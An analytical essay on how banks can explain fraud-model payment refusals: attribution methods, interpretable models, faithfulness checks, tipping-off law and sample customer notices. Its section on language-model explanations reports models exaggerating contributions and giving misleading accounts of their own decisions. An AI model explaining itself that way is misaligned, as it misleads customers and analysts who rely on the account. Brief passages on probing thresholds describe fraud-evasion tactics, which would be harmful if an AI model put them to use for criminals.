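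Retraining can also change the reasons. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared models of credit card default in Taiwan and found that the strongest and weakest predictors kept their ranks, while others moved a great deal. The first reason in a refusal message is therefore likely to be more reliable than the third.

A firm can exploit this flexibility. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which age was the most important input to a prediction about one person's income. Grouping ages into 12 bands for the explanation moved age to fifth place, although the model hadn't changed. A bank worried about an age discrimination claim could do the same and describe it as routine data preparation. It could also try several comparison groups and keep the one that produced the least embarrassing reason.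 To prevent this, the bank should fix the input format, blocks and comparison group before it sees any explanations, and record them along with the model version.

### Interpretable models or explanations afterwards

A bank can avoid many of these problems by using a model simple enough for people to interpret directly. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) restates the argument, associated with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, that interpretable models are often preferable for high-stakes decisions because explanations calculated after a complex model's decision may not match what the model did.

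The most promising candidate for fraud is the Explainable Boosting Machine, which *InterpretML* (2019) introduced. It is an additive model that learns a curve for each input, so a phone's contribution can fall gradually as the phone ages. It can also include a limited number of pairs:

log-odds = β₀ + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

A pair term could capture the extra risk of a new device combined with a new payee, and the bank could tell the customer about that combination directly. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that such models lose accuracy when the data depend mainly on combinations of many inputs.

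How much more fraud interpretable models miss varies widely between studies. *RIFF* (Martins, Bravo and colleagues, 2024) compared boosted trees with small sets of trees and rules that a person can read, using 3.5 million real transactions and the artificial account applications described earlier. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine* (2026) used 284,807 European card payments. *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026) tested logistic regression, the simplest additive model, on the same online payments that Uddin and Aziz used.

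| Data | Measure | Boosted trees | Simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real transactions | Fraud caught at a 1% false-alarm rate | 53% | 39% (small trees); 16% (experts' rules) |
| Account applications | Fraud caught at a 1% false-alarm rate | 25% | 21% (small trees) |
| European card payments | F1, which combines precision and the share of fraud caught | 0.81 | 0.83 (Explainable Boosting Machine) |
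| Online payments | Precision averaged over all thresholds | 0.69–0.70 | 0.41 (logistic regression) |

The gap on real transactions is serious. A bank with 1,000 frauds a day would miss 137 more. But Martins and colleagues, most of whom work for Feedzai, built the readable models from small samples of the training data and didn't test an Explainable Boosting Machine. Logistic regression also represents interpretable models poorly because it can't learn curved relationships.

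The favourable result for the Explainable Boosting Machine has problems too. The data contain only 492 frauds, and the boosted trees had to use the 18 inputs that the Explainable Boosting Machine had selected. The trees caught more fraud, 82% against 76%, but raised more false alarms. The data's publishers had also scrambled most of the inputs to protect privacy, so although the model is interpretable, the main reason for one prediction, that "V14" was −3.46, means nothing to a reader.

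No general ranking settles which interpretable method to use. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They could predict which method would do best at estimating quantities, but this was much harder for classification tasks such as fraud detection.

*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) reports that equally accurate additive models, which are interpretable, can learn visibly different curves, and correlated inputs make this more likely. The bank can state exactly what its model did, but another equally accurate model might have given different reasons.

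A bank should therefore compare a well-tuned Explainable Boosting Machine with its current model on its own payments. If the Explainable Boosting Machine misses only a few more frauds a day, giving thousands of refused customers exact reasons is probably worth the extra fraud. If it misses 137 more a day, the victims also have a strong claim to protection, and the bank can reasonably keep the boosted trees and explain them with TreeSHAP and rerun counterfactuals. It should not train a simple model to imitate the complex one and take the reasons from the simple model, because when the two disagree about a payment, those reasons come from a model that didn't make the decision.

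### When the reason is in other payments

A sequence model processes a customer's recent payments in order. It may score the €1,800 payment highly because a €1 payment came just before it, a pattern thieves use to test an account. "Unusual amount" would then be a false reason, since the same amount might have scored low without the earlier payment. The explanation has to cite the pattern itself, and the bank can test whether the pattern raised the score by removing the €1 payment and rerunning the model.

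A graph model links payments or accounts that have something in common and passes information along the links, so the reason for a decision may lie in other people's payments. The landlord's account might get a high fraud score because it once received money from an account that also paid a known money mule. The tenant could have avoided this only by not paying this landlord.

Uddin and Aziz's graph model linked payments that shared a card, or an address and product type. It had the best average precision on their final test, at 0.63 compared with 0.47 for boosted trees, but in cross-validation it led by only 0.62 to 0.60. They can't say whether the links caused the gain.

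Shanklin and colleagues' explanations of the graph model were perfectly stable, scoring 1.00, but they covered only the model's last stage. The inputs to that stage are numbers that already combine a payment with its neighbours, so an explanation might read "component 17 was high", which a customer can't act on. They also cite earlier research suggesting that, for some graph models, faithful explanations may not be a sensible goal.

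A model is easier to explain when it takes in links as named inputs. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes a system at the Singaporean bank OCBC with 47 such inputs, including the number of connected customers the bank has reported as suspicious. TreeSHAP can calculate each input's contribution exactly, but that does not settle whether the bank may disclose it.

### Explanations written by language models

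A language model can turn a list of contributions into fluent sentences, but those sentences can be false. OCBC's system gives the language model the ten largest contributions and instructs it to use nothing else. The bank tested three models on 20 confirmed mule accounts. Evaluators who didn't know which model had written each text scored the models 4.20, 3.65 and 2.55 for factual accuracy on a five-point scale.

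The most common errors included exaggerating contributions, occasionally by a factor of ten. A tenfold error would turn a contribution of +0.34 into +3.4 and rank it above the new phone in the running case. Every account in the test belonged to a mule, so the test doesn't show what the models write about an honest customer. The models are instructed to find "red flags", which will probably lead them to make innocent behaviour look suspicious.

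These texts were for analysts, who, unlike customers, can check the records. A bank also has little need for a language model to write refusal messages, because a few dozen reason codes with blanks for the date and amount would be enough. If the bank wants more natural wording, a program should compare every fact and number in the model's text with the calculated list, and send the standard version if anything differs.

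The risk is greater when a language model makes the decision and then explains it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether such explanations help other models predict the first model's decisions in similar cases. They generally did, but about 7% of explanations from the most advanced models, and 15% from small ones, were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong. If a bank sent 2,000 such explanations a day, a 7% rate would mean 140 seriously misleading ones, and readers could not identify them from the text.

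*Walk the Talk* (2025) proposes changing the facts in a question and checking whether those that affect the model's answer are the ones its explanation mentions. A bank could change the device recorded in a case and run the model again. If the answer changes but the explanation never mentions the device, the explanation is false, even if it sounds sensible.

### Checks a bank can run

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model behaved. Shanklin and colleagues compare three tests of faithfulness, including two common ones that involve changing the payment's data. The comprehensiveness test removes the reasons given and measures how far the score falls. The sufficiency test keeps only those reasons and measures how much of the score remains.

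Suppose a message about the additive model's decision gives only the new device as the reason. Removing the device lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.17, but the device alone would give a score of just 0.024. If the message gives the device, the amount and the payee, removing all three lowers the score to 0.002, and those three alone produce a score of 0.73. The longer message does better on both tests.

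The third test, infidelity, compares the change the contributions predict with the actual change. In the model where the device and payee interact, the Shapley value predicts that the old phone will lower the score by 3.2 points, but it lowers it by 4.3.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. This happens in the interacting model if the message has room for only one reason. Removing the device takes off 4.3 points and removing the amount takes off 2.6, so the comprehensiveness test ranks the device higher. But the amount alone adds 2.6 points and the device alone adds 2.1, so the sufficiency test ranks the amount higher. A bank that chooses its test after seeing the results can make either message look better.

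For a refusal, it makes sense to apply both tests to the decision itself. The first is whether the bank would have allowed the payment without the stated reasons, and the second is whether it would still have refused the payment with only those reasons. At a threshold of 0.10, the additive model's three main reasons together pass both tests, while the device alone fails both. The device and the night hour pass the first but fail the second, because they alone would give a score of only 0.057. Citing those two reasons gives a true counterfactual, but not a full account of why the bank refused the payment.

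Other checks look for different faults.

| Check | How to run it on the €1,800 | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Add the contributions to the baseline and compare with the real total of 1.6 | The calculation is only approximate, or the software has a fault |
| Repetition | Recalculate five times with different random samples | If the first reason changes, the samples are too small |
| Near-identical payment | Change the amount to €1,801 and the time to 01:11 | The model or the explanation is erratic |
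| Known answer | Explain a model trained on artificial payments whose true formula the bank wrote | The method can't recover reasons even when they are known |
| Counterfactual | Rerun each "if you had" sentence through the whole system, rules included | The sentence is false |

When a check on a near-identical payment fails, the model may be the cause. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that Shapley values are stable only if the model is. It gives an example in which age counts in favour of some people and against others of almost the same age. Customers who compared such explanations would reasonably conclude that the bank was making up its reasons.

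The counterfactual check should run on every message, while the other checks need only a monthly sample. The ten-second limit for instant transfers leaves little time for slow calculations. When Hwang, Lee and colleagues estimated Shapley values by sampling, 9,000 explanations took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or 9.6 seconds each. Rerunning a model with the old phone takes a fraction of a second. A bank whose model needs the slower method could immediately send the reasons it has tested by direct removal and follow with the full explanation, but a model whose full explanation can be computed in time would be better.

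## What the customer may not be told

Even when a bank knows exactly why its model stopped the €1,800 deposit, it may have to withhold part of the explanation from the customer. If it reports the payment to the authorities as suspicious, it is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. It may also have to withhold reasons that could help a criminal get the next payment through or that would reveal something about the landlord. These limits rarely justify giving the customer no explanation.

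### The ban on tipping-off

Tipping-off means unlawfully telling a customer that the bank has reported, or may report, a suspicion to the authorities. The law forbids it because a launderer who learns of a report can move the money before anyone acts.

From 10 July 2027, the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will apply directly. Article 69, in the official text on EUR-Lex, requires a bank to report promptly when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that funds or activities are connected with crime. The report goes to the national financial intelligence unit, a public body that analyses such reports. The duty has no minimum amount and covers attempted transactions, so the bank must report a suspicious payment even if it stops it. Under Article 71, the bank must hold a suspicious transaction until it has reported it and followed any instructions. If the unit doesn't object within three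 working days, the bank may go ahead after assessing the risk.

Article 73, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 73 Prohibition of disclosure* (2024), bars the bank and its staff from telling the customer or any third person about the report. They also can't reveal that they are assessing a transaction under Article 69, or that an analysis of money laundering may follow. The ban has no end date and covers assessments that ended without a report. The bank therefore can't reassure the tenant by writing "We considered reporting this and decided not to."

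The bank may speak to supervisors and investigators, to companies in its own group that follow the group's rules, and normally to another bank involved in the same transaction. The tenant's bank could therefore tell the landlord's bank about a report, which may help stop the money before it moves on. Lawyers, notaries, accountants, auditors and tax advisers, but not banks, may try to talk a client out of a crime without breaching the ban.

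### When the suspected crime is the fraud itself

Recital 86b of the new payment regulation extends the reporting duty to suspected payment fraud, so the tenant's bank might have to report the deposit even though the tenant is the likely victim and the money was legally obtained.

The tests for suspending and reporting a payment are very similar. A bank must suspend a payment when it has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud, and report it when it has "reasonable grounds" to suspect a crime. If courts treat these as the same test, a bank will have to consider reporting every payment it justifiably suspends for fraud. It must then explain the suspension without revealing that it has considered a report.

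Under Recital 86d of the Council of the European Union text, the bank's messages must describe the risk of fraud but may not disclose an assessment or report under the anti-money-laundering rules. Recital 90b takes the same approach to money that the payee's bank sends back. The payer's bank tells its customer that the payee did not receive the funds "due to fraud prevention measures". That phrase is a useful model because it mentions the fraud check but not a report. Berryman reports that the chair of Parliament's economic committee said in May that she would recommend accepting the text unamended, so the wording will probably survive.

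Courts are unlikely to read Article 73 as forbidding even this message, although its literal wording could. One analyst often makes a single assessment for both laws, so "We are checking whether this is a scam" might reveal an assessment under Article 69. But if that were forbidden, a bank could hardly ever send the notice that the payment regulation requires. The bank should still avoid terms such as "compliance review" or "referral". It can urge the tenant not to pay a suspected scammer, because a warning about fraud doesn't reveal a report.

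A delay can also reveal a report to the customer. If the bank reports the deposit on Tuesday, the three working days run until Friday, but the payment is due by the end of Wednesday. If the bank has neither executed nor refused the payment by Thursday, the customer could guess that it has made a report. If the bank still suspects fraud on Wednesday, it should refuse the payment under the fraud rules. It can also report the payment, and the customer sees an ordinary refusal.

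Article 76(5) lets customers obtain an explanation of an automated decision and challenge it, "except in relation to a report" (Springlex, *Article 76 Processing of personal data*, 2024). On a narrow reading, customers can't ask whether the bank filed a report but can ask why it closed their account. On a wide reading, the exception also covers any decision that followed from a report. The narrow reading is better because the wide one would deny many customers who lose their accounts the right to an explanation.

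Even on the narrow reading, the bank will have difficulty explaining an account closure that the report prompted. It can't mention the report, and it must not invent a commercial reason. It can often cite the underlying facts, such as "You received nine transfers from people you could not identify." If stating any of them would reveal the report, the bank should tell the customer only what it decided and how to complain.

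### The UK and the United States

The UK rules are mainly in the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, and the US rules are in the Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations.

| | EU, from July 2027 | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum amount for a report | None | None | Usually $5,000 for a bank |
| Deadline | Promptly | As soon as practicable | Normally 30 days, or 60 if no suspect is known |
| What the bank may not reveal | An assessment, a report or a possible analysis | A report or investigation, if revealing it is likely to prejudice an investigation | Anything that would show whether a report exists |
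| Effect on the payment | Hold for up to three working days, unless instructed otherwise | Up to seven working days for the authorities to object, then 31 days if they do | No general hold |

British banks have a little more freedom because tipping off is a crime only if it is likely to prejudice an investigation. *Refusal of payment orders* also requires them to give customers the reasons for a refused payment "if possible", unless doing so would be unlawful. In the UK, the tenant's bank arguably has no laundering to report if it stops the deposit before a fraudster receives it, because the tenant's savings are not the proceeds of crime until then.

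The US rules distinguish most clearly between a report and the transactions and documents behind it, which don't become secret just because the bank has used them in a report. A deposit the size of the tenant's would also normally be below the reporting minimum.

### Do explanations teach criminals to evade the model?

Banks also withhold reasons so that criminals can't use them to avoid detection, the argument that succeeded for Bunq in The Hague.

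In the additive model described earlier, ordering the deposit during the day would have lowered its score from 0.83 to 0.67. Suppose a thief has taken over the account and the refusal message mentions the late hour. The thief orders the payment again at noon, and the bank now asks for an identity check instead of refusing. If the bank sends the code to the newly registered phone, the thief receives it and can pass the check.

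Researchers call this problem strategic classification. In the model that Hardt and colleagues published in 2016, a firm announces its decision rule and people then change their behaviour if the benefit exceeds the cost. In a simple version, a criminal makes a change when

*G* × (*q*₁ − *q*₀) > *k*,

where *G* is the money at stake, *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the chances that the payment goes through before and after the change, and *k* is the cost of making it. Waiting until noon costs almost nothing, so it is worthwhile if it helps at all. Getting hold of the victim's old phone is much harder. If it costs the thief €1,000 in effort and risk, and raises the chance of success from 10% to 60%, the expected gain on €1,800 is only €900.

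The danger of disclosing a reason therefore depends on how easily a criminal can change the fact behind it. A model that relies on easily changed facts is weak even when the bank discloses nothing, because criminals can experiment. A thief could find the largest payment that goes through, to the nearest €50 between zero and €1,800, in six attempts by halving the range each time. Secrecy still helps if the bank locks the account after two or three refusals, but a gang with several stolen accounts can spread its attempts across them.

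Ghalme and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in theory, hiding a classifier's rule can also increase its errors. A firm can design its rule to allow for how people will react to it, but people who don't know the rule react to what they guess it is.

These are mathematical results, and no bank seems to have published a trial of whether its refusal messages increase fraud. A bank could run one by randomly including or omitting one risky sentence in those messages. Suppose 10% of criminals whose payments it refuses later get one through. Detecting a rise to 12% would take about 3,900 refused frauds in each group. The bank in the staffing example, which flags 800 frauds a day, could fill both groups in ten days if it refused them all, but it would have to wait for victims to report the later frauds.

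### What each reader learns

An honest customer and a criminal can read the same sentence and learn different things from it.

| What the bank discloses | What an honest customer learns | What a criminal learns | In the first message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact threshold | Very little of use | How far to adjust the next payment | No |
| Names of the factors in general | What kinds of data the bank uses | Almost nothing, since the payment regulation lists them | Yes |
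| "You used a phone you registered on Monday" | What to prove | That the bank noticed a fact the criminal already knew | Yes |
| "It would have gone through at noon" | When to try again | When to try again | No |
| "It would have gone through from your old phone" | A way to pay | Little for a thief without that phone, but useful to a scammer coaching the customer | Only if scams are unlikely |

The score itself is a borderline case. The Dutch data protection authority considers that people can ask for it, but a customer who learns that a refused payment scored 0.83 also learns that the threshold is no higher than 0.83. A gang that collected scores from many refused and executed payments could work out the threshold quite accurately. The bank should therefore give out the score only on request, after checking who is asking.

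Customers who ask for reasons are probably more likely to be honest than all customers whose payments are refused. At a fraud score of 0.83, only 17% of payments are legitimate. If honest customers were ten times as likely as criminals to ask for reasons, they would make about two-thirds of the requests, so refusing all requests would mostly affect honest customers.

### Facts about other people

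The hardest case is the earlier one, in which another bank has warned about the landlord's account. That warning is at most an allegation, and Springlex's text of Article 76 requires banks that use data on criminal offences for anti-money-laundering checks to have procedures that distinguish allegations from investigations, proceedings and convictions.

The bank can often protect both the tenant and an innocent landlord by describing the scam without accusing anyone. For example, it can warn the tenant that "criminals advertise flats they do not own and ask for a deposit before a viewing". The tenant then knows what to check, and the warning would be just as appropriate if the landlord were honest.

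Facts about a device need similar care. If the bank writes "Another customer has used this phone", the message could reveal a partner's secret account, which might endanger them if they are planning to leave an abusive relationship.

### Exemptions for preventing crime

Article 23 of the GDPR allows EU or national law to restrict people's data rights where this is necessary and proportionate to prevent or investigate crime. A bank has to identify a law that creates the restriction, such as the ban on tipping-off, because it can't rely on Article 23 alone.

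The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 has a broader exemption, which lets a firm withhold certain information or access to personal data to the extent that providing it would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. As originally passed, the exemption did not remove the rights about automated decisions. A bank could therefore be allowed to withhold the reason for a decision but still have to give the customer a human review.

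The words "to the extent" mean the bank must consider each piece of information separately, and the UK regulator tells firms to apply exemptions case by case. In the €1,800 case, the bank could leave the late hour out of a message that a thief might read, but it would have little reason to leave out the new phone. If the customer then visits a branch with a passport and the analyst has ruled out a scam, the bank no longer has that reason to withhold the hour, though the ban on tipping-off would still apply.

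A bank can decide in advance which categories of detail to leave out of the first message to a customer, since it can't judge each case individually within ten seconds of receiving an instant transfer. If the customer asks for more, the bank can have a person reconsider what was left out.

### Two notices about the €1,800

In the first version of the case, the new phone and the new payee raised the score, and no report is in question. The bank writes:

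> We have paused the transfer of €1,800 that you ordered on Tuesday. Our fraud-detection software did this without any staff involvement. The risk was higher because you used a phone you registered on Monday and had never paid this person before. Criminals sometimes advertise flats they do not own, so we advise you not to pay another way until you have been inside. You can reply here or call us at any time, if possible by 5 p.m. on Wednesday, and a person will decide whether to send the payment. A tenancy agreement will help. We always leave out our exact risk levels and anything we must keep confidential by law. You can complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

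In the second version, the customer used their usual phone. The score was high mainly because another bank had warned about the landlord's account, and the bank is considering a report. It writes:

> Our fraud-detection software paused the €1,800 transfer you ordered on Tuesday, and no member of staff took part. The risk was higher because the amount is high for you and you had never paid this person before. Criminals sometimes advertise flats they do not own, so we suggest not paying another way until you have been inside. You can reply here or call us at any time, if possible by 5 p.m. on Wednesday, and a person will decide whether to send the payment. A tenancy agreement will help. We always leave out our exact risk levels and anything we must keep confidential by law. You can complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

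The notices differ only in the reasons they give, and the customer already knows those facts. If the bank used a shorter or vaguer notice whenever it was considering a report, customers could learn to recognise it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals involve a report. If the bank sends the vague notice in all 50 cases and in 19 (2%) of the other 950, then 50 of the 69 customers who receive it (72%) are the subject of a report. If everyone receives the same notice, a customer can infer only the general rate of 5%.

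The second notice is true but leaves out the most important reason. To keep the notices uniform, the bank therefore cannot use the word "mainly" in either, so customers in ordinary cases get a slightly less exact explanation than it could have given them. The second customer can still respond usefully, because a viewing and a tenancy agreement address the concern about the landlord. No court has ruled on such a notice, but it probably gives as much information as the two laws allow.

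The safest way to keep the notices alike is to generate them from the fraud file alone, with software that has no access to reporting decisions. The bank should also send them equally quickly whether or not it has filed a report, and keep reports out of the files that its complaints staff and AI agents can open. An employee who says "I can't discuss that" only when there is a report reveals that the report exists, as a vague letter would.

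When a bank rejects a payment that a customer ordered through another company's app, it must give that company any reason it would immediately give a customer who ordered directly, according to the EBA's *Provision of rejection reasons for payment orders initiated via PISPs*. The ban on tipping-off also covers what the bank tells that company.

### How often banks give no reason

BFM.ru's *Исследование* (2026) reports on a Russian study which found that banks gave no reason for a block in 20% of cases. The researchers want banks to label blocks imposed by AI. BFM.ru also mentions a growing number of complaints on social media. If the study drew its cases from those complaints, the true share could be lower, since people with an unexplained block have more reason to complain. The Dutch survey described earlier found a similar share, 19%, but its question was not limited to banks. Neither figure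 shows how often the law prohibited an explanation.

Sometimes the bank may not know why its system flagged a transaction. Roussos and Hajduk (2025), in *Harnessing AI for AML/CFT*, note that customers may want to know the reason, but that the decisions of complex models are hard to explain. If the bank doesn't know the reason, telling the customer "We can't tell you for security reasons" would be untrue and would hide the bank's failure to choose a model it can explain.

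Privacy First argues that the EU's anti-money-laundering authority ignores customers in its draft guidelines on monitoring. The group wants banks to tell customers about the monitoring, so they can judge whether a bank is asking for more data than it needs. This demand is modest, because a description that every customer receives can't tip anyone off.

Under the new EU payment regulation, a bank that refuses to refund a payment the customer says they did not authorise must give its reasons and supporting evidence, even if it has concluded that the customer committed the fraud. It would be odd for a tenant accused of nothing to be told less. A bank that uses the uniform notice can give nearly every such customer a reason, so it should require a named legal ground and a second person's approval for any refusal it sends without a reason.
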